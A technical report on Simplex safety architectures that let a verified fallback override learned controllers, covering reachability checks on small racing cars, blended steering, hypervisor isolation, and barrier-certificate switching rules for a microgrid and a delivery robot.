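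If every check ran past its time limit, the plant would carry out the rest of the reserve plan and then repeat its last command. A car, for example, would stop and stay stopped. Slow computing would therefore keep the system from doing its task before it made the system unsafe, provided that the module can always deliver the next stored command on time.

The reachability computation was fast enough for the robots. The program represented the reachable sets by zonotopes, which can slant and so reduce the wrapping effect. With seven robots and uncertain measurements, the module has to compute a reachable set in 28 variables, which took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. With disturbances at every step, it took about 2 milliseconds, and the robots' control period was 300 milliseconds. These timings don't show that the permanent-safety test remains valid under disturbances. The test depends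 on the robots following straight paths, which a disturbance that keeps changing their velocities could bend.

Simulating the aircraft takes much more computation. On the same laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would therefore take 15 × 60/55, or about 16 seconds, but the F-16s need a new decision every two seconds. With a processor for each aircraft, the same check would take about 1.1 seconds, and faster code than the researchers' Python program would also help. Neither case study included a missed deadline, so only the proof supports the claim that the system handles one safely.

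### Blending the two commands on a small car

A group at Vanderbilt University mixed the two controllers' commands instead of choosing between them. Its one-tenth-scale car, DeepNNCar, carries a camera and a Raspberry Pi computer. One controller is a neural network, trained on 6,000 images, that computes a steering angle from the camera image and the current speed. The other is a conventional lane-detection program that can steer only straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side.

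Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, blended the controllers' outputs instead of switching between them, for two reasons. A sudden switch can itself be harmful, as when a pacemaker jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute and makes the patient dizzy. Their fallback, a lane detector, was also unreliable. It labelled only 89.6 per cent of test images correctly, and in the curves at 0.65 m/s it drove the car off the track ten times in ten laps, compared with eight for the network.

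The car's steering command is

θ = W₁θ₁ + W₂θ₂,

where θ₁ comes from the network, θ₂ comes from the lane detector, and the weights W₁ and W₂ add up to 1. An ordinary Simplex system is the special case in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0.

Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, compared two ways of setting the weights. The simpler one uses the network alone unless the controllers' steering angles differ by more than a threshold. It then uses weights of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the lane detector and slows the car down.

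The other method uses reinforcement learning to choose both the weights and the speed. Its reward is v(1 − t), where v is the speed and t is 0 when both edges of the lane are visible, ½ when only one is and 10 when neither is. Higher speed therefore increases the reward only while the car stays on the track. The method gave the network a weight of 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near curves and 0.8 in them.

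Compared with the network alone, the car left the track 40 per cent less often with fixed weights and 60 per cent less often with learned ones, and it drove faster, at about 0.4 m/s. The comparison is rough because the network and the lane detector each drove ten laps at every fixed speed, whereas the blended strategies varied their speed and the researchers grouped their departures from the track by speed afterwards. Each of these groups might therefore represent far fewer than ten laps. The tests also took place on the track where the car had learned its weights.

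Blending lengthened the control cycle from 80 to 130 milliseconds, so a car moving at 0.4 m/s travelled 5.2 centimetres per cycle instead of 3.2. When the Raspberry Pi overheated, the car passed the choice of weights to a nearby computer over Wi-Fi. To allow for the delay, it travelled at most 0.09 metres per cycle, the distance it needed to react before a turn. This limited its speed to 0.69 m/s with a 130-millisecond cycle and 0.45 m/s with a 200-millisecond cycle.

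The blended design loses the guarantee that the plant stays safe once the fallback takes over. That guarantee requires the fallback to have full control from a recoverable state, but a blended command may be one that neither controller would have issued. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, and the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² while the fallback commands braking at 1 m/s². With weights of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the fallback, the car still accelerates at 0.6 m/s². If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers equally far right, equal weights send the car straight into it.

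Ramakrishna and colleagues accept this limit and recommend blending only for soft constraints, which a plant may violate with some penalty, such as staying on a laboratory track made of tarpaulins. *Dynamic Simplex* (2023), by Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt, returns to the balance between safety and performance.

### A network and its monitor on one chip

Networks also make timing harder to guarantee. They usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which developers optimise for average speed, so a computation occasionally takes much longer than usual. In 2009, Bak's group isolated untrusted software by moving the trusted parts to a separate chip. Giorgio Buttazzo's group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa keeps trusted and untrusted software on one chip and separates them with a hypervisor. This thin layer of software runs directly on the hardware and gives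 each operating system its own processor cores, memory and devices.

In September 2025, Nesti and colleagues presented a general design with two working machines, and a journal published it in 2026. Three of them have positions or shares in Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the design.

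One machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely at its end. A network with 769 adjustable parameters runs under Linux on three processor cores. The fallback and the decision module run on the fourth core, under a small real-time operating system, and only that system can access the motor and sensors. The switching rule uses an ellipsoid, as in the Simplex designs of the 1990s. The fallback takes over when V = xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when V falls below 0.1, which puts the state inside an ellipsoid about a third as wide. The fallback also takes over if the network's command is late.

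In a demonstration, someone pushed the rod and the network began to lose control of it. The fallback took over, brought the rod back to near upright and returned control to the network. In 10,000 measurements, the complete path from the sensors through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

The safety proof requires a check on the state to which the network's next command will lead, but the pendulum's switching rule tests only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were tight, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also ran simulations from states on the ellipsoid's surface with the model's parameters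 changed by 5 per cent, and the fallback recovered the pendulum every time. These results are good evidence that the rule is safe for this pendulum, but they don't prove it. The buffer in the original Simplex design would have covered the unchecked period with almost no extra computation, because the module would only have had to switch at a lower value of V.

The other machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. Its network steers using three lidar distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The fallback controls only the rover's speed. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a closer one. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a human operator allows it to continue. The researchers set these zones by experiment because wheel slip on the smooth floor made braking hard to predict.

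They tested the front zones by driving the rover toward a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the decision module triggered a stop within one control period of 100 milliseconds. Communication between the two sides of the chip took at most 10 microseconds in more than 99 per cent of 10,000 measurements, a negligible part of the control period.

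In another test, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The fallback limited the speed in several places, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. However, the run did not prove that the side zones were adequate. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers had made these zones smaller to avoid unnecessary stops, on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the rover's protection at the sides depended partly on the component it was supposed to guard against.

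## Real-time reachability on a one-tenth-scale car, 2022

The rover in Pisa slowed and stopped at distances its designers had found by experiment. Three years earlier, a group at Vanderbilt University had programmed a small racing car to compute, twenty times a second, where it could be during the next second. They adapted the 2014 reachability algorithm, which Taylor Johnson, a member of the group, had helped develop. Musau and colleagues tested the method with learned controllers, first on a track with traffic cones and then, in a second study, with other moving cars. Musau's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), gives further measurements from both studies. Bak was on its examining committee.

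### The car and its equations

The car is an F1/10, also written F1TENTH, a low-cost, open-source design that many research groups use. It carries a lidar, a stereo camera, motion sensors and an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer. In the Vanderbilt experiments, the untrusted controller controlled only the steering. A separate throttle controller held the speed at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s.

For the reachability computation, Musau and colleagues used a bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel in the middle. The state has four variables: the position x and y, the heading θ and the speed v. They change as follows:

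x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v/L) tan δ,  v′ = −cₐv + cₐcₘ(u − cₕ).

Here δ is the steering angle, u is the throttle input and L is the distance between the front and rear wheels, 0.45 metres. The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it points. The third gives its turning rate, which increases with speed and sharper steering. In the fourth, the car's speed under constant throttle approaches cₘ(u − cₕ), closing about 63 per cent of the remaining gap every 1/cₐ seconds.

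The group fitted cₐ, cₘ and cₕ to recorded drives, separately for the simulated and physical cars. The fitted cₐ is 1.96 in simulation and 2.98 on the physical car, so the simulated car takes about half a second to complete 63 per cent of a change in speed, and the physical car takes about a third of a second. The model ignores sideways slip, which is reasonable for this car below about 5 m/s.

In validation drives, the model's mean squared error was 0.003 for the simulated car and 0.000675 for the physical one. For a position in metres, these correspond to typical errors of about 5.5 and 2.6 centimetres. The group first accounted for such errors in the reachable sets in the later study.

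### Four controllers trained without obstacles

The untrusted controllers in the first study included the two networks described at the start of this report, which learned by imitating a path-tracking controller. The camera network uses a design called DAVE-2, which other researchers had developed to steer a full-sized Lincoln. It has 1,595,511 adjustable weights, over 300 times as many as the small lidar network. (The paper gives the lidar network 4,685 weights, but its layer sizes imply 4,865.)

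The other two controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for progress along the middle of the track, which encouraged fast laps. One has the same layers as the lidar network and was trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm. The other computes a steering angle as a weighted sum of 271 lidar distances, without a neural network. Its training algorithm, augmented random search, had matched more complicated methods on standard simulated walking tasks.

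All four controllers were trained on a simulated track without obstacles, with the car moving at 1 m/s. Their training therefore did not include the cones, the higher speed or the physical track.

The fallback was a gap follower, a conventional program that steers towards the largest gap in the lidar's view. Musau and colleagues chose it because it is simple and avoids obstacles well in practice, but they did not prove that it keeps the car safe.

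### One check every 50 milliseconds

In each control period, the program receives the car's current state and the steering command that the untrusted controller has just issued. It then does the following:

1. It holds the command constant and uses face lifting to compute boxes that cover the car's motion over the next second. The first run uses steps of 0.1 seconds.
2. It compares each box with the obstacles as soon as it has computed it. Every cone has a box around it, and the walls are rows of closely spaced points that the program also converts to boxes. Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap in both x and y, which takes only four comparisons.
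3. If a box overlaps an obstacle, the program abandons the run, halves the step and starts again, in case the alarm is false. It also repeats a run that found no overlap with a finer step if there is time.
4. Before each new run, it estimates whether the run will finish within the time budget of 25 milliseconds. If not, it stops and returns its latest result.

If the result is unsafe, the gap follower takes over. The untrusted controller regains control after its commands pass 25 checks in a row, which takes at least 1.25 seconds. In the second study, the group required 30 checks, or at least 1.5 seconds.

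Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon after measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. The 25-millisecond budget leaves half of the control period for other tasks.

The first run produces about 10 boxes, the second 20 and the third 40. The work is proportional to the number of boxes, k, so it doubles each time the step is halved. The papers incorrectly give the complexity as O(2^k), which would mean that going from 10 boxes to 20 multiplies the work by about a thousand. The mistake doesn't affect the program, which correctly estimates that the next run will take twice as long and adds a margin.

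In simulation, the program completed about four runs with a budget of 10 milliseconds and five with 25 milliseconds. Its fifth run uses steps of 6.25 milliseconds and 160 boxes. This extra accuracy made little difference to how often the untrusted controller could drive. At 1 m/s on a track without cones, the camera network's share of the driving time rose from 77 to 80 per cent, and the lidar imitator's stayed at about 95 per cent. Most of the remaining interventions must therefore have had causes other than coarse boxes.

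### Simulated laps among traffic cones

The first study included 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each. The group combined four controllers, three speeds, two time budgets and a track with or without cones, and ran each of the 48 combinations 30 times. On the track with cones, the simulator placed six at random and gave their positions to the decision module.

The car collided in 93 runs. Musau and colleagues describe this as a 93.5 per cent success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour, but that figure counts every collision-free run as a success, including any that would have been safe without a Simplex system.

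The collisions were concentrated in a few combinations. The two imitation networks had 53 collisions in 240 runs at 1.5 m/s, a rate of about 22 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the other 1,200 runs.

Musau and colleagues say the simulation needed a longer horizon because the simulator's friction model differs considerably from the physical car's behaviour. When they lengthened the horizon in later simulations, the collisions stopped. They kept the one-second horizon in the published results so that the simulated and physical experiments would be comparable.

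The following table shows the share of time each untrusted controller was in control on a track without obstacles, with a budget of 25 milliseconds.

| Untrusted controller | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Simulated, 1.5 m/s | Physical, 0.5 m/s | Physical, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 94% | 80% | 56% | 12% | 10% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 100% | 95% | 43% | 24% | 14% |
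| Lidar network, reinforcement learning | 50% | 10% | 9% | 26% | 10% |
| Linear controller | 69% | 50% | 32% | 21% | 24% |

The two lidar networks have identical layers, but at 1 m/s in simulation the one trained by imitation drove 95 per cent of the time and the one trained by reinforcement learning drove 10 per cent. The second had learned to lap as fast as possible and took turns aggressively, so its commands failed the check much more often. Adding cones reduced the imitation networks' share of driving time at this speed to 54 per cent for the camera network and 61 per cent for the lidar network.

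### The physical car

The group made 80 runs with the physical car, five for each combination of four controllers, two speeds and two time budgets. The car never collided with anything, but the learned controllers drove it for only about 9 to 26 per cent of the time. The gap follower drove it for the rest.

Most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, while the simulated track was at least two metres wide everywhere. A lap was about 13 metres, compared with 30 to 50 metres in ordinary F1/10 races. The group left out the cones because there was so little space. Unlike the smooth simulated walls, the real ones were stacked flexible hoses whose ridges and occasional gaps gave the lidar irregular readings.

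Musau and colleagues consider the size of the track the main difficulty, although the networks also performed worse in real surroundings. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the track size and the surroundings changed at the same time. A simulation of the narrow track would have shown how much of the drop in performance was due to its width.

If the runs were independent and equally risky, 80 runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3.7 per cent per run. The runs are also better evidence about the gap follower than about the networks, because the gap follower did most of the driving. The experiment does show that the complete system could drive a car around a real track with controllers trained only in simulation.

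The physical experiments also tested whether a small computer could finish the checks on time. With a budget of 25 milliseconds, at most 0.07 per cent of the checks overran on average, or about one a minute. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent overran. The average check with the 25-millisecond budget took about 10 milliseconds, because the program abandoned many runs as soon as it found an overlap. It kept halving the step down to a minimum size set for numerical accuracy.

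The simulation missed its deadlines more often, in about 2 to 5 per cent of checks with the larger budget. Musau explains that one computer ran both the simulator and the controllers, so its operating system often paused the reachability program to run something else. On the physical car, the group moved the learned controllers to a separate computer, partly because the camera network would have used much of the Jetson's capacity. The timings therefore don't show that the whole system could run on the car's own computer.

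Even on the physical car, a few checks may have taken longer than a control period. For the camera network at 1 m/s, the longest check in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.8. Such a large spread across five runs suggests that one run contained a check of around 60 milliseconds. The car travels only 6 centimetres in that time, but a safety proof would have to allow for the delay.

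In the 2014 design, an unfinished computation counts as a failed test, so the fallback takes over on time. Musau and colleagues' safety check must finish before it returns a result, so an overrun delays the decision. They used ordinary Linux and the Robot Operating System, a collection of robotics software, neither of which guarantees when a program will run. They suggest using a real-time operating system or reserving a processor for the safety check. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues still describe guaranteeing completion times as a major challenge for reachability checks on embedded computers.

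### Holding one command for a whole second

The check assumes that the untrusted controller's latest command stays the same throughout the one-second horizon, but the controller issues a new command every 50 milliseconds. The assumption makes small steering corrections look much more dangerous than they are.

Suppose the car is driving down the middle of a straight track at 1 m/s, and the network briefly steers 20 degrees to the left. In one control period, the car's heading changes by about 2.3 degrees. If the car held that steering angle for a full second, its heading would change by 46 degrees and it would move 0.38 metres to the side. On a track less than a metre wide, its front wheels would hit the wall. The check therefore rejects the command, even if the network would have straightened the wheels in the next period.

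The same problem affects a car driving straight towards a wall. If the car keeps its direction and its speed of 1.5 m/s, it covers 1.5 metres in one second, so a wall 1.2 metres away triggers an alarm. But the car can stop in 0.75 metres if it brakes at 1.5 m/s², the rate in the earlier wall example. If it drives on for one more period before braking, it needs 0.825 metres.

Musau and colleagues acknowledge that holding the command fixed is quite conservative. To avoid this, the program would have to predict the network's future commands, which depend on future sensor readings. For the lidar network, it would need a model of what the lidar would measure from each possible position. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues used such a model in *Case Study* to analyse a similar car before deployment. The camera network is harder because nobody knows how to generate a meaningful set of camera images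 for all the states in a box.

The 2014 design avoids this difficulty because it follows the untrusted command for only one period, then switches to the fallback, whose equations are known. The Vanderbilt check follows the untrusted command for the entire second and does not test whether the gap follower could recover.

### Alarms that come too late

Because the check omits the fallback, it can also pass a command when the car is already certain to crash. Suppose the floor is slippery and the car can brake at only 0.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s with a wall 1.8 metres ahead, the predicted path is still 1.5 metres long, so the check passes the command. But stopping takes 1.5²/(2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres. Unless the car can steer around the wall, it will hit it at 0.67 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

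For a car driving straight at a wall, the necessary horizon follows from a short calculation. Let v be its speed, b its braking rate, T the control period and H the horizon. The check can pass with the wall only slightly more than vH away, and the car then travels vT before the next check. The remaining distance must be enough to stop:

vH − vT ≥ v²/(2b), or H ≥ T + v/(2b).

At 1.5 m/s, this gives 0.55 seconds for braking at 1.5 m/s² and 1.55 seconds for braking at 0.5 m/s². The group's one-second horizon is therefore almost twice as long as necessary in the first case and about a third too short in the second. A 1.55-second horizon would raise alarms 2.3 metres from any wall straight ahead, which would leave a network little opportunity to drive on a small track.

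This trade-off helps explain why a longer horizon removed the collisions in simulation. The longer horizon does not make the system provably safe, because the calculation assumes a fallback that brakes in a straight line, while the gap follower keeps driving and steering. Nobody had computed the gap follower's recoverable region, so the horizon it would need was unknown.

An inevitable collision state is one from which every possible future leads to a crash. Musau and colleagues state that their system can enter such a state. They say that the reachability algorithm has provable guarantees but the complete architecture doesn't. The architecture would need a verified fallback and a verified switching rule to have them.

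They left out this verification because they wanted to study reachability as a switching rule, and verifying a capable real-time driving controller would have been a substantial project of its own. Braking to a halt would have been much easier to analyse because the only obstacles were walls and cones. But a car that stops in front of a cone may stay there, because the network keeps receiving the same sensor readings and issuing the same rejected command. The gap follower keeps the car moving to a place where the network's commands may pass the reachability check again.

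### Racing against other cars

In the second study, Musau and colleagues added moving opponent cars. The decision module computed reachable sets for these cars too and rejected a command if the controlled car's set overlapped an opponent's. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s and used the gap follower to avoid collisions.

The group tested three options for the untrusted controller: the camera network, the gap follower, and a path tracker that followed the middle of the track and ignored obstacles. The fallback was a slower gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre.

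The group simulated each combination of controller, speed, traffic and obstacles five times with a Simplex system and five times without one. The results table labels the traffic levels "2 opponents" and "3 opponents". These counts probably include the controlled car, because Musau and colleagues write that they limited the simulation to two or three vehicles, as each extra car slowed it down.

The following table shows the number of runs out of 30 that had a collision, totaled over the three speeds, with and without static obstacles.

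| Untrusted controller | "2 opponents", alone | "2 opponents", with Simplex | "3 opponents", alone | "3 opponents", with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 13 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Camera network | 22 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| Gap follower | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Simplex reduced the number of runs with a collision from 81 to 22 out of 180. The improvement was clearest for the path tracker, which crashed in 34 of its 60 runs without Simplex and in none with it. Without Simplex, it crashed in every run with static obstacles at 0.5 m/s, although about 97 per cent of its commands passed the check. With Simplex, 94 per cent still passed. This is a good use of the architecture, since the controller drove well almost everywhere and needed intervention for a few hazards.

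The camera network improved less. At 1.5 m/s in the "2 opponents" case, it crashed in 80 per cent of the runs with static obstacles and 60 per cent of those without. At 1 m/s, it crashed in 40 per cent of the runs in both conditions. The Simplex system helped, since the network had crashed in every run without it, but the remaining collision rate is too high for a safety system.

The Simplex system raised the number of runs in which the gap follower crashed from 6 to 10. At 0.5 m/s in the "2 opponents" case, the gap follower had no collisions on its own, with or without static obstacles, but crashed in all ten runs with Simplex. Musau and colleagues nevertheless write that collisions meaningfully decreased for both the gap follower and the camera network. They don't discuss the two cases responsible for the increase.

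The collisions may have happened because the fallback was too slow. Only about 17 per cent of the commands passed the check in these cases, so the fallback probably drove most of the time at 0.3 m/s or less, and an opponent travelling at 0.5 m/s could catch up with it. But the same fallback also drove much of the time at the higher speed settings, where there were no collisions. The cause could also be a particular starting arrangement or a software fault.

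All 22 collisions with Simplex occurred in the "2 opponents" case, and none in the 90 runs with an additional car. More traffic is unlikely to have made the track safer, so something else about the arrangement probably mattered. The number of runs was also small. A combination with no collisions in five independent runs could still have a true collision rate as high as 45 per cent. The runs may not have been very independent either, since in one of the gap follower's failing cases the share of commands that passed had a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points across runs.

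The tests without Simplex also indicate how conservative the check is. In the "3 opponents" case with static obstacles at 1 m/s, the gap follower completed all five runs without a collision, yet the check labelled 36 per cent of its commands unsafe. Musau and colleagues explain that the gap follower often steers close to the walls because it aims for the largest opening. If the car held such a command for a second, it might hit the wall, but the gap follower corrected its course in time.

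### Moving obstacles and inevitable collisions

A safe fallback is harder to define when other cars are moving. A stopped car won't hit a wall, but another car can still hit it. An opponent can also swerve into the car's path so suddenly that no steering or braking command avoids a collision.

Musau and colleagues cite three requirements for avoiding inevitable collision states. The decision module must consider how its own car can move, how the surroundings will change, and what happens over an infinite time. They argue that reachable sets cover the first two but that an infinite horizon is infeasible in practice, so the best option is a horizon long enough to make collisions unlikely.

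That conclusion is too pessimistic for a track without moving obstacles, because a finite check is enough if it ends with the car stopped away from a wall. With other cars on the track, the designer would also need to assume something about their behaviour, for instance that they won't drive into a stationary car. The group assumed that opponents try to avoid collisions but might drive aggressively.

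In later simulations, as in the first study, a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions. It also led to much heavier use of the fallback, which Musau and colleagues consider acceptable only in some applications.

### Uncertain measurements and constants

The program normally starts from one measured position, speed and heading, and uses fixed constants in its equations. The group studied the effects of uncertainty in these measurements and constants over more than 6,000 one-minute runs.

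The group tried representing uncertainty in the model with intervals for the three constants in the speed equation and for disturbances to the car's speed and heading. These intervals widen the boxes, so the check rejects more commands.

The car's position usually comes from a localization program, which compares lidar readings with a map. One common method, a particle filter, keeps many guesses of the car's position and heading and gives more weight to those that match the readings. Its estimate can be several centimetres off and change abruptly between readings.

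The network drove the car 77 per cent of the time when the system had information that a real car doesn't have. When the car used particle-filter localization instead, the network's share of the driving time fell to less than 2 per cent. A slow gap follower then did almost all the driving, under a monitor that required a lot of computation.

Even modest errors in position and heading can widen the reachable set considerably over a one-second horizon. Suppose the position is uncertain by 10 centimetres in each direction and the heading by 5 degrees. At 1 m/s, the heading error could put the car another 9 centimetres to either side after one second. Together, the two errors widen the set by 19 centimetres on each side, or 38 centimetres in total, before the program adds any over-approximation. That is more than a third of the width of a one-metre track.

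The wait before control returns magnifies the effect of false alarms, because the network drives only if its last 30 commands have all passed. A check can therefore pass most commands and still leave the network with almost no time in control. If each check independently had a probability p of raising an alarm, the network's share of the driving time would be (1 − p)³⁰. A share of 77 per cent corresponds to alarms in about 0.9 per cent of checks, and a share of 2 per cent to alarms in about 12 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real alarms tend to come in clusters, for example in a narrow bend.

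Better localization would reduce the number of false alarms, and a shorter wait would reduce their effect, provided that switching remained stable.

### Later work with the same car

The next project in this line of work, *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023), uses reachable sets to plan a route instead of vetoing commands. It combines predicted regions for moving opponents with sensor data to find the space the car can safely use. It bounds part of that space with straight lines, and an optimiser looks for a good trajectory between them. This avoids an abrupt change of controller, but the optimiser has to find a suitable trajectory in every control period. Experiments showed that the method was feasible for avoiding obstacles, but the paper leaves tests on the physical car for future work.

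By September 2026, researchers were testing reachability methods on the car at much higher speeds. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates how safe the car's current state is at speeds of up to 10 m/s. Its developers trained it on 20 simulated tracks and evaluated it on three others. The network's input includes an overhead map of the free space around the car, because a lidar scan alone can miss what lies behind a sharp bend.

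On the physical car, the network protected a deliberately poor driving program. Without the network, the program crashed three times in its first lap. A laptop beside the track did all the computing, as a separate computer had done for the learned controllers at Vanderbilt. The newer method learns its estimate in advance, which avoids computing a chain of boxes in every period, but the estimate can be wrong.

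## Switching rules prepared in advance and safety filters, 2017 to 2026

A car that computes reachable sets twenty times a second repeats nearly the same work on every lap. Between 2017 and 2026, several groups moved most of this work back to design time, when a computer can work on a proof for minutes or hours. The decision module then only evaluates a formula or looks up a result. The ellipsoids of the 1990s worked the same way, but the newer methods also handle nonlinear plants and can cover more of the recoverable region.

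### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h of the plant's state which proves that a given controller keeps the plant safe. It has to meet two conditions:

1. h is negative at every unsafe state.
2. While the controller drives, the rate of change of h satisfies h′ ≥ −γh wherever h is positive, for some fixed positive number γ.

The second condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, which is always positive. The plant therefore cannot reach an unsafe state, where h is negative. If the controller is a Simplex fallback, every state with a positive h belongs to its recoverable region, and showing this does not require computing a reachable set.

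The ellipsoid is a special case with h = 1 − V, because V decreases while the fallback runs, so h increases. Other certificates can fit the recoverable region better. For a car at distance d from a wall, approaching it at speed v with a fallback that brakes at rate b, one choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after stopping. During braking, d and v²/(2b) both decrease at rate v, so h stays constant and meets the second condition. This h is positive in every state from which the car can stop short of the wall.

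In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2017), Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier certificates to identify the recoverable region of plants with several operating modes. Each mode has its own function, and an extra condition ensures that a jump between modes cannot lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. A program searches for polynomials to serve as these functions by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Numerical errors can make the search return a wrong answer, so the group checked every certificate with Z3, a program that looks for counterexamples.

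One of their examples was a water tank whose level had to stay between 0 and 11. The certificates covered levels from 0.04 to 10.97 and took about a second to find and 0.2 seconds to check. In the other example, a car had to stop at or before a stop sign at position 11.3. The program found a certificate only when the researchers treated the sign as being at 10, so the rule is slightly conservative.

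The decision module still computed a reachable set online, but only for the next control period. The certificate replaced the harder part, which was to show that the fallback could recover from there and stay safe indefinitely.

### A switching test based on derivatives

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, removed the remaining online reachability computation. Their decision module predicts h at the end of the control period from its present value and its rates of change. If the untrusted controller proposes a command u, the prediction is

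ĥ = h + h⁽¹⁾T + h⁽²⁾T²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾Tⁿ/n!,

where T is the control period and h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th time derivative of h under the command u. This is a Taylor polynomial, and its error is at most

λ = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all states within the plant's operating limits.

The engineers derive the polynomial and the error bound before deployment. The untrusted controller may control the plant if ĥ − λ is positive and the plant is too far from its operating limits to cross them within one period. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

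The car in the earlier example moves at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1.5 m/s², so its h is d − 0.75. Under full acceleration of 2 m/s², h falls at 3.5 m/s, or by 0.175 metres in one control period of 0.05 seconds, and the error of this first-degree prediction is at most 0.0058 metres. The car therefore passes the test if it is more than 0.75 + 0.175 + 0.0058 = 0.9308 metres from the wall. This is the same distance as in the original Simplex design, but the new test uses the command actually issued, so a coasting car may continue until it is 0.825 metres away.

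The 2022 proof has a gap because it treats ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period, although ĥ predicts h only at the end. In principle, h could dip below zero and recover before the next test. The module could rule this out by using the smallest value of the polynomial over the whole period. The gap probably matters little in the group's experiments, where a period lasts only 3.2 milliseconds.

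### A neural controller for a microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own energy sources. The controller had to keep the output voltage of a solar installation within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller, and the untrusted controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The certificates were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, depending on which other sources the microgrid included.

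To measure conservatism, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the decision module switched after 127.4 periods on average, and without the switch the voltage would have passed its limit after 130.2. The module acted about 9 milliseconds before that point. Part of this margin was necessary, because the fallback needs room to bring the voltage back.

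In ordinary runs the network never triggered a switch, and it brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 102 to 116 for the fallback. An attack program then searched for inputs that would make the network fail, starting from 100,000 states for each of three microgrid configurations. It found 8, 6 and 5 altered states in which the network issued an unrecoverable command, so few that they would be easy to miss in ordinary testing. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did under Simplex.

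The certificates came from a simplified model of the microgrid. Its voltages differed from those of the more detailed simulator by 0.04 to 0.12 per cent on average, and the 2022 proof did not account for this error. In November 2024, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* added a bound on the model's error and support for plants that change modes. According to the journal version of the same title, the module still switched only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

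### A delivery robot that waits 12.45 seconds

A certificate needs a suitable formula, which may be hard to find. Jäger and colleagues at the technical university in Freiberg instead used simulation to map a recoverable region for their 2025 path-tracking system. Their robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Husky, was meant to deliver parcels on pavements two metres wide, so it had to stay within one metre of its planned path.

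The fallback steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path and drives at up to 0.5 m/s. The researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They call this simulation-based reachability analysis, but it is not a proof because it covers only the sampled states and paths. Within the region they selected, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 0.05 metres in one control period, so they reduced this bound to 0.631 metres and had the decision module switch to the fallback at the edge of the smaller region.

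The longest recovery in that region took 12.45 seconds, which became the dwell time, the minimum time the fallback stays in control after a switch. The following table shows simulated results on a track with right-angled corners. The untrusted controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers stopped training one of them early so that it would make dangerous mistakes.

| Controller | Largest deviation from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
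|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Partly trained, alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Partly trained, with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the one-metre limit. The paper's text gives the largest deviation as below 0.9 metres, but the table includes one of 0.936 metres. That is well above the 0.681 metres predicted in simulation. Jäger and colleagues attribute this difference to the sharp corners, which their random paths did not cover.

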